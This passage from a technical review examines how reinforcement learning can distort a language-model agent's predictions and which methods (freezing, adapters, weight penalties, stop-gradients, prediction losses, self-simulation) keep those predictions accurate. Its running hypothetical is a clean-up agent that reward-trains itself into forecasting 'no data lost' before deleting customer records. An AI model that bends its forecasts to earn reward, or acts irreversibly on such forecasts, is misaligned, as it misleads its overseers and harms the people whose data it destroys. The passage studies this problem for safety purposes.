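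Training only 13 numbers could still change the world model. Such a small update cannot store many new facts, but a tendency to forecast "no loss" when in doubt takes very little information, perhaps a single number that shifts many forecasts in the same direction. The 13 numbers also change every weight matrix that shares them. These experiments measured success at mathematics, so they show that adapters hardly limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, but not whether adapters reduce its side effects on predictions.

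### Penalties on important weights

A developer can also leave every weight trainable but charge for changes to weights that matter for earlier knowledge. *Elastic weight consolidation*, the best-known method of this kind, minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where L is the loss on the new task, θᵢ⁰ is the original value of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which the developer computes on text that represents the knowledge to protect. For the clean-up agent, this could be a collection of server replies.

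In the three-weight example, the predicted reply does not depend on u, so u has a Fisher information of zero, while s has 0.25. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus this penalty, with λ = 1. As the command becomes more probable, the reward pushes s up less strongly, and the penalty brings s back towards zero while u keeps rising. When the agent runs the command 99% of the time, s is only about 0.04 and the predicted probability of "0 records lost" is 0.51. The penalty therefore makes training rely mostly on u, without anyone having to select that weight in advance.

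It can do so only if there is such a route. If the command could become more probable only through s, training would produce some distortion, up to the point where any more would add more penalty than reward. The penalty doesn't rule out any change, and it protects only the predictions that the developer's sample represents. For small changes, it approximates the KL divergence on that sample, ignoring interactions between weights. It therefore works much like a KL anchor on old text, but without processing that text again at each step.

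The measured results come from supervised training. Pandey compared three methods on the four tasks, measuring forgetting from the moment the model finished learning each task:

| Method | Forgetting | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training all weights | 19.9% | 64.5% |
| Penalty on important weights, strongest setting | 15.5% | 67.0% |
| Adapters of rank 8 | 0.6% | 59.5% |

Adapters nearly eliminated forgetting but had the lowest final accuracy because the model had learned less. Adding the forgotten share back to final accuracy implies that the fully trained model averaged about 79% on the tasks just after learning them, and the adapted model only about 60%. Pandey used the same learning rate for both, but Thinking Machines found that adapters work best at about ten times the rate for full training. The adapters were therefore probably undertrained, and the comparison exaggerates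 how well they preserve knowledge at a given level of new learning. The penalty runs also used different random seeds, so their row is only roughly comparable.

The trade-off between learning and forgetting may be quite different in reinforcement learning. Adapters only slightly reduce how much the model learns, and the model forgets little even without them, so there is less forgetting for them to prevent.

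### Selective freezing between training stages

Some developers alternate between reinforcement learning and supervised training, and one stage can undo the work of the other. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) protect the results of reinforcement learning by temporarily freezing some weights. After each reinforcement learning stage, their method measures how much each block of weights has changed and combines this with a running average from earlier stages. During the next supervised stage, it freezes the blocks that changed most by this measure, then unfreezes them for the next round of reinforcement learning.

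This keeps the values of the chosen blocks fixed during the supervised stage, but their function may still change because the blocks around them do, and the next reinforcement learning stage can alter all the weights. The method also protects the policy while the network learns new knowledge, whereas the clean-up agent needs its knowledge protected while its policy is trained. A developer could reverse the method by training the network to predict server replies, noting which blocks changed most, and freezing those blocks while training for reward.

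One finding suggests that restricting which weights can change would make training less effective. Yuan and colleagues trained one model with reinforcement learning and one with supervised training, then randomly undid half of the changes to each model's weights. The average score on six tests fell from 35.5% to 29.9% for the reinforcement learning model, but only from 29.3% to 28.4% for the supervised one. Reinforcement learning apparently makes few superfluous changes. However, undoing changes after training is harsher than freezing weights beforehand, because the remaining weights can't be adjusted to compensate. The success of tiny adapters suggests that training could often make up for frozen weights in this way.

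### Stop-gradients

The methods so far restrict which weights can change, regardless of the loss. A *stop-gradient* instead restricts how far back the gradients from one particular loss propagate. It is written sg(x) and returns x unchanged, but the training program treats it as a constant when computing gradients.

Suppose a network computes a feature h = w from a constant input of 1, and an action module multiplies the feature by m. With w = 2 and m = 0.5, the output is 1. If the target is 3, the squared error is 4, and its gradients are −8 for m and −2 for w, so a training step increases both weights. If the module reads the stop-gradient sg(h) instead of h, the output and the gradient for m stay the same, but the gradient for w is zero. The module then learns to use the feature without changing it.

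The stop-gradient prevents only this loss from changing the weights behind it. Any other loss can still change those weights, and developers usually want them to change.

### Knowledge insulation in a robot model

The clearest example comes from robotics, where many developers start from a *vision-language model*, a language model that also takes in images. Such a model can recognise a spoon and interpret an instruction to put it away, but it generates tokens too slowly for smooth movement. Developers therefore attach a smaller network, the *action expert*, which takes the large model's activations as input and produces joint movements. The company Physical Intelligence built its π0 model this way and trained both parts together. When its researchers told π0 to clear away a spoon, it picked up a piece of trash.

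Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, attribute such errors to the action expert's gradients. The expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients are of little use to the vision-language model, or *backbone*, and may disrupt what it has learned. Driess and colleagues use a stop-gradient to keep the expert's gradients from reaching the backbone, and train the backbone on actions in a different way.

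The two networks interact only in their attention layers. In attention, each position computes a query, compares it with the keys of other positions, and uses the resulting weights to average those positions' values. The action expert reads the backbone's keys K_b and values V_b, but the backbone reads nothing from the expert. Wherever the expert uses these keys and values, Driess and colleagues replace them with sg(K_b) and sg(V_b), where sg is the stop-gradient operation. *FineART* (2026), which describes a robot dataset and a model with the same design, explains why this makes the expert's gradient on the backbone exactly zero. The keys and values are the only path from the backbone to the expert's output, and the stop-gradient blocks gradients along that path at every layer.

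Training then has two losses. The action expert learns by *flow matching*. The program mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ω to get τa + (1 − τ)ω, where τ is between 0 and 1, and trains the expert to predict ω − a. When the robot runs, the expert starts from pure noise and uses its predictions to turn the noise into a movement in a few steps. The backbone learns to predict the same recorded movements as discrete *action tokens*, along with answers to questions about images and other general data. The robot never executes the action tokens, which are used only to make the backbone's activations useful for control.

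Driess and colleagues think the stop-gradient makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions. When they froze the backbone completely and trained only the action expert, the model scored 0% on folding shirts and on putting household items in a drawer. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) explains that the activations of a model not trained on robot data lack what the expert needs.

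The full method also trained faster than π0, which needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. The speedup probably comes more from the action tokens than from the stop-gradient, because an older model that learned only from action tokens trained just as quickly. Learning both kinds of output adds about 20% to the training computation, but the faster learning more than offsets this.

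On the drawer task, set in a scene the robot had not seen in training, the method followed instructions better than both π0 and a version without the stop-gradient. Its advantage in overall task performance was less certain. Physical Intelligence reports p-values of 0.049 on the drawer task and 0.083 on shirt folding for the comparison with the version without the stop-gradient. That version also followed instructions well in several tests when the training data included general images and text. The general data helped most with unfamiliar objects, and the stop-gradient helped mainly when that data was missing.

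Two differences from the clean-up agent limit what a developer can conclude from this. First, the robot models learned by imitating recorded movements, with no reward signal, so training could not favor false predictions for the reward they brought. Second, the backbone was also trained on the same movements as the expert, in a different format, so the stop-gradient blocked the expert's training signal but did not keep the backbone from learning to act. The equivalent for the clean-up agent would be to block the gradient from a separate command module while rewarding the backbone for writing good commands. The reward would then reach the predictions through the backbone's own training.

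### Later support and contrary results

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists knowledge insulation among the refinements now in use, and *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) describes its use in Physical Intelligence's later π0.6. The strongest support comes from *Wiring Matters* (2026), which added a different kind of module, one that predicts how a robot can handle an object. The robot succeeded in 96.2% of simulated tasks with a stop-gradient and 85.5% without one. Without the stop-gradient, it did worse than a robot with no added module. It still performed perfectly on tasks with a unique object but lost some of its ability to connect an instruction with the right object.

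For action experts, other developers found the opposite. X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) compared four ways to train a robot model, starting from the same vision-language backbone, on five tasks with real robots:

| Training | Average task progress |
|---|---|
| Action tokens, expert's gradient reaches the backbone | 57.0% |
| Stop-gradient first, removed later | 49.6% |
| No action tokens, expert's gradient reaches the backbone | 36.6% |
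| Action tokens, stop-gradient throughout | 31.9% |

The version with the stop-gradient came last, although Driess and colleagues recommend training this way. Its action expert learned more slowly and ended with a larger error. Without the stop-gradient, the expert supplied only about 5% of the backbone's total update later in training, but that share apparently mattered. All four versions scored nearly the same on questions about images, with the stop-gradient version marginally ahead.

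Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, separated the two ingredients by training models with and without action tokens, and with and without the stop-gradient. All the models also trained on general images and text. The table gives the average share of a route or task completed in simulation:

| Model | Tokens, gradient blocked | Tokens, gradient allowed | No tokens, gradient blocked | No tokens, gradient allowed |
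|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 60.0% | 70.3% | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| Robot arm, rebuilt π0.5 | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| Robot arm, MolmoAct2 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

Blocking the gradient reduced performance in all six comparisons, usually more when there were no action tokens to replace the gradient. In a simpler test, Hancock and colleagues compared predicted routes with recorded ones, and the driving models with action tokens were about equally accurate with and without the stop-gradient. The difference appeared only when a model's own steering determined its next input.

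The order of training also matters. When the driving backbone learned action tokens for 100,000 steps before the action expert was added, the model completed 64.8% of the route with the gradient blocked and 64.6% with it allowed. Blocking the gradient seems to do little harm if the backbone already represents what the expert needs. It may also make driving safer, since this staged training led to more at-fault collisions when the gradient reached the backbone. Each condition was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the smaller gaps.

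The studies disagree mainly about performance at the robot's task. Their findings on preserving knowledge are easier to reconcile. A stop-gradient helps when nothing else maintains the backbone's earlier abilities, and adds little when training also includes general images and text. It also doesn't protect those abilities from the effects of learning action tokens. In early runs, the X Square Robot team found that learning action tokens could substantially lower scores on questions about images unless training included enough other data.

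### Removing only the harmful part of the gradient

A stop-gradient blocks helpful signals along with harmful ones. Singh (2026), in *AEGIS*, lets the expert's gradient into the backbone but removes the part that would disturb earlier knowledge. Before training, the method records the mean and variance of each layer's activations on 3,000 questions about images. During training, it measures how far the current activations have drifted from these values and computes a second gradient, g_r, for the drift. If a step along the task gradient g would increase the drift, their inner product is negative, and the method uses

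g′ = g − (⟨g, g_r⟩ / ⟨g_r, g_r⟩) g_r

For example, if g = (3, 1) and g_r = (−1, 1), the inner product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (2, 2). Its inner product with g_r is zero, so a small step along it changes the drift by almost nothing. Singh applies the correction separately to each layer. About half of the layers needed it at a given step, but on average it removed only 0.62% of the gradient's squared length.

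After 1,500 steps of learning to control a robot arm, with no general data in the mix, the models answered these shares of a set of questions about images correctly:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60.15% |
| All weights | 57.36% |
| Adapters | 59.32% |
| Stop-gradient with action tokens | 59.61% |
| AEGIS | 60.23% |

AEGIS preserved the original score, but the differences were small and the training run was short. Training with AEGIS also took about 40% longer than ordinary training. Singh measured how well the action expert fitted recorded movements, not whether a robot could complete tasks. Hancock and colleagues' driving results show that these two measures can differ.

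The guarantee is also weaker than the formula suggests. The optimiser rescales each entry of the corrected gradient before changing the weights. If it halved the second entry in the example, the step would follow (2, 1). The inner product of (2, 1) with g_r is −1, so the drift would grow again. The method also tracks only averages. If the clean-up agent came to represent dangerous folders as safe and an equal number of safe folders as dangerous, the mean and variance of its activations could stay the same.

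### Which kind of insulation each method secures

Only one arrangement keeps reward from directly changing any of the weights behind the agent's predictions. The developer would put a stop-gradient between the backbone and a separate command module, train that module for reward, and train the backbone only to predict the server's replies. The backbone would also have to produce the written forecast, because reward would still shape a forecast written by the command module. Even then, reward would influence which commands the agent runs, and so which replies the backbone learns from.

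| Method | Weights | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing early layers | Only in those layers | Only what those layers represent, for a given text | No |
| Adapters | Only in the saved checkpoint | No | No |
| Penalty on important weights | No | Approximately, on text like the developer's sample | No |
| Freezing between stages | Only in the frozen blocks, until their release | No | No |
| AEGIS | No | Only averages of the activations, approximately | No |
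| Stop-gradient, backbone also rewarded for actions | No | No | No |
| Stop-gradient, backbone learns only from observations | Yes | For a given text and the same training observations | No |

The last column is the same throughout because these methods control how predictions change, while use depends on what the policy does with them.

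## Training one network to predict and to act

A developer can also let the reward change every weight and, as training goes on, use the environment's replies as targets to correct the network's predictions. Each training episode already contains these replies, but ordinary reinforcement learning masks them out of the loss.

In the earlier three-weight example, u affected only the command, v affected only the predicted reply "0 records lost", and s affected both, so the reward distorted the prediction through s. Suppose the server gives this reply half the time, and a prediction loss is strong enough to hold the forecast at that frequency. Then v falls as s rises. When the probability of the command reaches 99%, u is about 3.1, s about 1.5 and v about −1.5, and the forecast is still 0.50. The prediction stays accurate even though the reward has changed s. The command does not depend on v,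 so the change in v that corrects the forecast does not affect what the agent does.

### A prediction loss on the agent's own episodes

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* describes a method of this kind, PaW, which minimises

L = L_RL + λ L_WM

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss. L_WM penalizes the network for giving a low probability to the observation that followed an action, and λ scales this penalty. Separate masks restrict L_RL to action tokens and L_WM to observation tokens, but both losses update the same parameters.

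The program can compute both terms in one pass because a language model's output at each token does not depend on later tokens. Appending the server's reply therefore cannot change the probability that the network gave to the command before it. The prediction loss affects commands only in later episodes, by changing the network's weights.

PaW trains the network to predict replies only at the 75% of steps where the agent's action had the lowest average log-probability per token, on the theory that the agent has more to learn where it was undecided. Many replies also contain unpredictable text, such as product codes. The standard loss for a token with probability p is −log p, which pushes the token's score up with strength 1 − p, so an unpredictable code gets nearly the maximum push. PaW instead uses 1 − p as the loss, which changes the push to p(1 − p), close to zero for such a code. PaW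 also drops any token whose probability is already above 0.2. When people examined 1,000 of the lowest-probability tokens from a simulated web shop, they found that 81% were surface details like product codes and 0.2% carried information critical to the task.

This loss suits a shop better than a storage server. Suppose the clean-up agent gives a probability of 0.001 to the token that reports lost records, and the server then reports them. The standard loss pushes that token's probability up with strength 0.999, while PaW's does so with strength 0.001. The agent therefore learns as little from a disaster it considered almost impossible as from a random code. The clipped loss also does not make probabilities accurate. If a reply has only two possible wordings and reports lost records 10% of the time, training raises a forecast of 5% to 20%, where it stops, and leaves any forecast between 20%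 and 80% unchanged.

The weight λ on prediction falls as the agent improves, so training shifts from prediction toward the task. For each group of attempts at a task, λ is 1 minus the ratio of the average reward to the maximum reward. If five of eight attempts succeed, λ is 0.375, and if all eight succeed, it is zero. But if a clean-up agent is rewarded simply for running the command, it can earn the maximum reward by always running it. λ then stays at zero, and training no longer corrects the agent's predictions.

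### Effects on success and on prediction

One of the tests was ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can. Adding PaW to GRPO raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 70.0 to 77.9%, averaged over three training runs. In the web shop, the rate rose from 60.6 to 68.6%. A seven-billion-parameter model gained only three points on ALFWorld, less than the typical variation between runs. The largest gain was in the web shop, where a small Llama model went from 4.0 to 62.2%. With plain GRPO, that model had hardly ever made a rewarded attempt it could learn from, whereas the prediction loss supplied a training signal even when every attempt failed.

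The prediction test is more relevant to insulation. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had to pick the true next observation from eight candidates; the other seven resulted from different actions in the same situation. It was right in 28% of cases before training, 22% after GRPO and 42% after PaW. The drop after GRPO is only about 15 of 256 cases, so it is weak evidence that training on reward damaged the predictions. The gain from PaW's added loss is much clearer.

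*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that type commands into a terminal, as the clean-up agent does. With plain GRPO, the models completed more tasks but barely changed in how well they predicted the terminal's output. Adding the prediction loss sharply reduced prediction errors, even on episodes from a different model. It also raised the success rate on TerminalBench-2.0, a hard public benchmark, from 2.70% to 5.17% for an eight-billion-parameter model and from 5.17% to 10.79% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

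Shrivastava and colleagues used the standard −log p loss, which had made PaW slightly worse than plain GRPO on ALFWorld. The loss weight may explain the difference, since theirs was fixed at 0.05 and PaW's can be as high as 1. When they raised theirs to 0.2, the agent in some runs collapsed into issuing commands with predictable but useless output. Evidently, learning to predict and learning to act can each interfere with the other when they share a network.

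### Letting the policy choose what to predict

Most of a long observation may be irrelevant to the agent's decisions. In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) train the network to predict only the relevant parts. Their method splits each observation into units, such as sentences or product listings. It shows the policy one unit at a time and measures the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to the agent's actual next response. Units that score more than half a standard deviation above the average for that observation become prediction targets. The method also gives less weight to targets that the network already predicts well.

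On questions that require several searches, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 18.88% correctly when trained with GRPO alone, 17.71% when it also learned to predict whole observations, and 22.06% when it learned to predict selected targets instead. Selecting targets also did better with all the other models and algorithms tested, usually by one to three points.

The selection gives the policy control over what the world model learns. Suppose the server replies to the clean-up command with three sentences: it freed 40 gigabytes, it removed 14 customer records, and it rebuilt an index. The agent then responds that the disk has space again. If the three sentences score −0.4, −1.2 and −1.1, the threshold is about −0.7 and only the first becomes a target. An agent that has learned from its reward to disregard customer records would then get no training in predicting their loss. Ran and colleagues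 note that the score measures correlation, so a high-scoring unit need not have influenced the response.

### Prediction first, reward later

Another option is to train in stages. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the first stage rewards the model only for its predictions. The model sees the history and an action, reasons about the effect, and writes the next observation. An embedding model then turns the predicted and real observations into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. In ALFWorld, the reward is 1 if the cosine similarity of the two lists is above 0.8, and 0 otherwise. The second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning for completing tasks.

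The first stage alone raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%, although it gave no reward for completing a task. After both stages the model reached 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for the second stage alone. Supervised training on the same observations cut success to 2.8% and lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 10 points, compared with about two points for the rewarded version.

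Annotators who did not know which model had written a prediction judged 11% of predictions acceptable before the first stage and 67% after it. Both figures describe the model before the second stage, which trains it for task success and has no term to keep its predictions accurate. The reward can also miss small but important errors. In a separate customer-service test, the researchers scored structured tool replies by word overlap rather than by embeddings, because one missing value may barely change an embedding. The embeddings of "0 records deleted" and "14 records deleted" could also differ very little.

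### Mismatched observations and coin flips

A model that predicts better after training and also acts better has not necessarily acted better because of its predictions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this by repeating the prediction stage with the content of the predictions corrupted. They used the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld and compared four conditions:

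- no training;
- rewards for predicting the true next observation;
- rewards for predicting a mismatched observation, taken from a different step in the training data;
- a coin flip, which gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random.

The mismatched targets are real observations in the right style, so they remove only the link between an action and its effect. The coin flip removes all information about the environment from the reward. All three trained conditions used the same prompts, optimiser, KL anchor and number of training steps.

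Another language model then judged 1,200 predictions for whether they got the action's effect right, ignoring wording and details that nobody could have foreseen. For the success rates, each agent made 64 attempts at every task, either with a list of the currently permitted actions or without one:

| Training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt, with list | Solved at least once in 64, with list | Success per attempt, no list | Solved at least once in 64, no list |
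|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

With the list, true observations raised success per attempt by 25.8 points. Mismatched observations raised it by 23.1 points, about nine tenths as much, but left the model worse at prediction than before any training. Coin flips produced nearly three quarters of the gain. If the agents had succeeded because they knew what their actions would do, wrong targets should have removed most of the benefit.

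Che and colleagues separated prediction from action more clearly in a further control. They scored the predictions as before but shuffled the scores within each group, so a prediction might receive another's reward. With mismatched targets, shuffling stopped the model from learning the wrong effects, and its prediction accuracy rose by 22 points while its success per attempt fell by about three points. Shuffling lowered both when the targets were true.

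They also compared the trained models at 710 fixed points in the game. The model trained on true observations gave the real outcome roughly 10,000 times higher odds over a false one than the model trained on mismatched observations did. Yet after reasoning, the two models chose similar actions, and both differed from the untrained model. In one episode, a model trained on mismatched observations wrote that the microwave would not heat the apple, considered the stove, and then used the microwave anyway, which worked.

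All three kinds of training reduced failed and repeated steps. With the list, 63% of the untrained agent's steps failed to produce an executed action, and a quarter repeated an earlier cycle. After training, failures fell to 14–20% and repetition to about 2–3%. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* had attributed a similar drop in invalid and wasted actions to better knowledge of the environment, but the audit shows that such a drop can occur even when that knowledge doesn't improve.

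The same pattern appeared when a teacher model's word-by-word guidance replaced the reward. With true observations, 59.1% of predictions were correct and the success rate was 29.3%, compared with 43.8% and 26.7% with mismatched observations. Results from a second game, ScienceWorld, add little evidence because success per attempt stayed below 2% in every condition.

### How random rewards can help

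The coin-flip result seems paradoxical because the reward is independent of the response. Its product with the policy gradient therefore averages to zero, so a small step has no preferred direction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three competing explanations for gains from random rewards in mathematics. GRPO's limit on the size of each update may favour the model's existing tendencies, the model may have seen the test questions before, or a strong model may be harmed less by wrong rewards.

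Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the starting model itself affects how much random-reward training helps. They trained two versions of an OLMo model, saved at different points in its original training, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Another version rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after random-reward training on meaningless questions when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, but it never exceeded 23% without that instruction. Random updates can apparently bring out an ability that the model has but seldom uses.

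The coin-flip figure may not generalise to other model families, because Che and colleagues used only Qwen2.5 models. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random rewards had raised a Qwen2.5 mathematics model's score by 21.4 points but added little or nothing to the scores of Llama models, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards made reasoning worse. When Che and colleagues extended the test to web browsing from screenshots, also with a Qwen2.5 model, coin flips raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts from 34.8% to 39.8%. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs, which Mao and colleagues found to be wide when rewards are random.

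### What true observations add

Advocates of world-model training can still cite success per attempt. When the agent could choose from a list, true observations gave the best result, 37.3% against 34.6% for mismatched ones and 30.4% for coin flips. The 2.7-point lead over mismatched observations is not much larger than the standard deviation of 2.1 that *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports across three runs of the same training. The lead disappeared once the agents had eight attempts at each task, which suggests that correct predictions help an agent pick the right action the first time more than they widen the range of tasks it can do. Without the list, true observations gave the worst result of the three.

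Two earlier controls test different questions from the audit, although their results seem to contradict it. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* includes a run that rewarded only correct formatting, and its success rate reached 15.1%, half the rate achieved with coin-flip rewards. Under GRPO, a formatting reward soon stops having any effect because every response in a group earns it. Coin-flip rewards almost always differ within a group, so the weights keep changing. The formatting control therefore rules out exposure to the data as the main cause, but not the effect of continued updates.

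*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* reports the other control. On ALFWorld, GRPO alone scored 70.0%. Adding training on the true action-observation pairs raised this to 77.9%, compared with 72.2% when actions were paired with the wrong observations and 69.8% when the targets were random tokens. Correct content therefore accounted for most of the gain. But unlike the models in the audit, these agents were also training for task success, which by itself teaches an agent to avoid invalid actions and loops. In the audit's models, even meaningless updates could bring that improvement. If so, true observations can add something once an agent has learned to avoid these errors. Testing this would require running the audit's controls through a second stage of training for task success.

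### Accurate predictions that the policy need not use

There is evidence that co-training insulates content. PaW's model predicted the effects of actions better after training for reward than before it, which no method for restricting weights has shown. The audit's result on insulation of use is discouraging. It found that a network's predictions can become much better or much worse while its choices hardly change, so neither a high success rate nor a high prediction score is evidence that the choices depend on the predictions.

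ALFWorld may make the separation look larger than it is. An agent can do fairly well there by trying sensible actions and not repeating itself, and a wrong guess about a microwave wastes one step. Following the clean-up rule, by contrast, requires a forecast, and a mistake can't be undone. An agent whose rewards depended on such forecasts might learn to use them, though the prediction loss does not require it to.

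The loss also trains a different prediction from the one in the rule. It improves the probabilities that the network gives to the server's reply after the command is issued, while the reward still trains the forecast that the agent writes beforehand. The agent could write "no data will be lost", issue the command, and then give a high probability to a reply that reports 14 deleted records. To use the better prediction, the developer would have to stop the agent before the command runs, have the network write a predicted reply, and make permission to run the command depend on that text.

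## One language model as both simulator and planner

Several agents already predict the environment's reply before they act and use the prediction to choose an action. At each step, the surrounding program prompts a language model to propose some actions, write what the environment would return after each, and score how promising each result is. The program then executes the action with the highest score. If the same model writes and scores the predictions, the method is called *self-simulation*. The clean-up agent would write the server's likely replies to the clean-up command and to a backup, score both, and then run the action with the higher score.

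### Searching a tree of imagined states

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, built an early system of this kind, RAP. Two prompts, c and c′, make one model serve as both policy and world model:

P(a | s, c) and P(s′ | s, a, c′)

The state s is a short text. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order, the text describes where each block is. The model proposes a move a when given prompt c, and writes the arrangement s′ that would result from the move when given prompt c′.

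RAP looks for a good plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined states. Each round has four steps:

1. Starting at the present state, the program follows promising actions down the tree until it reaches a state with no branches yet.
2. The model proposes several actions there and predicts the state after each.
3. The model continues from one of these states, action by action, until the imagined plan ends.
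4. The program uses the rewards along the path to update Q(s, a), its estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s.

In the first step, the program picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

where N(s) counts the visits to state s, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried action a there, and w sets how much the search favours neglected actions. Suppose the clean-up agent has imagined ten futures, eight that begin with a backup (Q = 0.5) and two that begin with the clean-up command (Q = 0.4). With w = 1 the values are 1.04 and 1.47, so the next round explores the command.

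The model can also supply the rewards, as the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) notes. One reward is the probability the model assigns to the action. Another is the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether a step is correct. A third is the share of sampled predictions that agree with the most common one. If the clean-up agent predicts "no data will be lost" in nine of ten samples, the third reward is 0.9 regardless of what is on the disk.

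In Blocksworld, a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters solved 100% of two-step problems, 88% of four-step problems and 42% of six-step problems with RAP. With step-by-step reasoning alone, it solved 17%, 2% and 0%, and ten attempts at each problem raised this only to 23%, 7% and 0%. But the model had outside help with RAP, because the search considered only moves that the rules allowed and part of the reward came from comparing the predicted arrangement of blocks with the goal. On school mathematics problems, where the model had no such help, it answered 51.6% correctly when RAP combined several search paths, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote over ten ordinary answers.

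### Imagining a web page before clicking

A web agent can't always undo an action, such as submitting an order. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces WebDreamer, an agent that predicts the results of possible actions before choosing one. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposes actions, discards irrelevant ones, and describes how the page would change after each remaining one. It then rates each predicted result as task complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages several ratings for each action, executes the one with the highest average, and starts again from the real page.

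WebDreamer completed 37 of 100 tasks on live websites, while an agent that acted without simulating completed 26. On three sites that the researchers hosted, the success rate was 23.6% with simulation and 17.6% without it. An agent that explored those sites with real clicks and reset them afterwards reached 26.2%, but took four to five times as long as WebDreamer.

To test whether the simulations mattered, Gu and colleagues removed them and had the model rate the bare actions. Most of the gain disappeared. Removing the simulations also removed all the text describing each action, so the comparison can't show whether the model benefited from correct predictions or just from the extra text.

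The agent was less effective when it imagined two or three steps ahead, because it tended to propose actions that would complete the task even if they were not available on the predicted page. All the imagined futures then looked fairly successful, so the scores no longer distinguished good first actions from bad ones. A model conditioned on success makes a similar error when it predicts that its risky actions will succeed.

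*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) had already given reason to doubt the predictions. In its tests, GPT-4o picked the right one of ten web actions 53% of the time, and 73% of the time when it was shown the actual result of each action. But when four models had to pick the true next page from two options, they were right only about 55% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

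### Agents that predict before they act

Some agents from 2026 consult a separately trained world model, as in *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Some improve their predictions with a memory of past interactions, as in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026). Others use one model, trained to predict, as both simulator and planner.

Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, had one model design molecules. In their prompt, the model names a candidate molecule, predicts its properties, and only then calls a program that measures them. If s is the normalised measured score and D is the prediction error, the reward for a step is

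(1 − α)s + α(1 − D)

where α sets the weight on accuracy. In an agent that refined its designs over several steps without this training, adding predictions raised the best score from 4.07 to 4.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 across runs. Training with the reward raised it further to 4.39. In a separate test on the household game ALFWorld, the score rose from 30.0 without predictions to 43.6 with the full method.

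This reward does penalise false forecasts, but it can overlook some because a whole attempt earns only the reward of its best step. With α = 0.5, a good molecule with an accurate forecast might earn 0.85, and a poor one with a wildly wrong forecast 0.15. If both steps are in the same attempt, the attempt earns 0.85, and GRPO gives the tokens of both forecasts the same advantage. A clean-up agent under this scheme could fail to predict one disaster without losing any reward if another step in the same attempt went well.

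*Qwen-AgentWorld* instead trained a model only to predict what environments return, and then used it as an agent. On terminal tasks, the model sometimes explicitly predicted the next reply in its reasoning, and the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3% after the training. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model predicted that a new delivery route would be enough, and it ran out of time trying variations. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before checking any route, added the list's addresses to the recipient table, and solved the task. This example is persuasive, but the paper did not test its overall gains with the controls that Che and colleagues used, in which training on wrong observations helped nearly as much as training on true ones.

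### Replacing the simulation with other notes

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested what the imagined outcomes contribute. Chen and Chen built a planner like WebDreamer's for ALFWorld and varied only the note attached to each candidate action. The scoring model rated one candidate at a time from 1 to 9, based on the task, the recent history and the candidate's note.

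The experiment used 1,590 decisions from 267 games. Each decision offered four actions, one of which was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had left. A planning program, given the location of everything, computed the shortest remaining solution after each action, which identified the best choice exactly. Guessing would be right about 26% of the time. The same model wrote the simulations and scored them, except in a later test that used another model's simulations.

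| Note beside each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Filler text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Purpose of the action, with no prediction | 69.6% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Own simulations, shuffled among the actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
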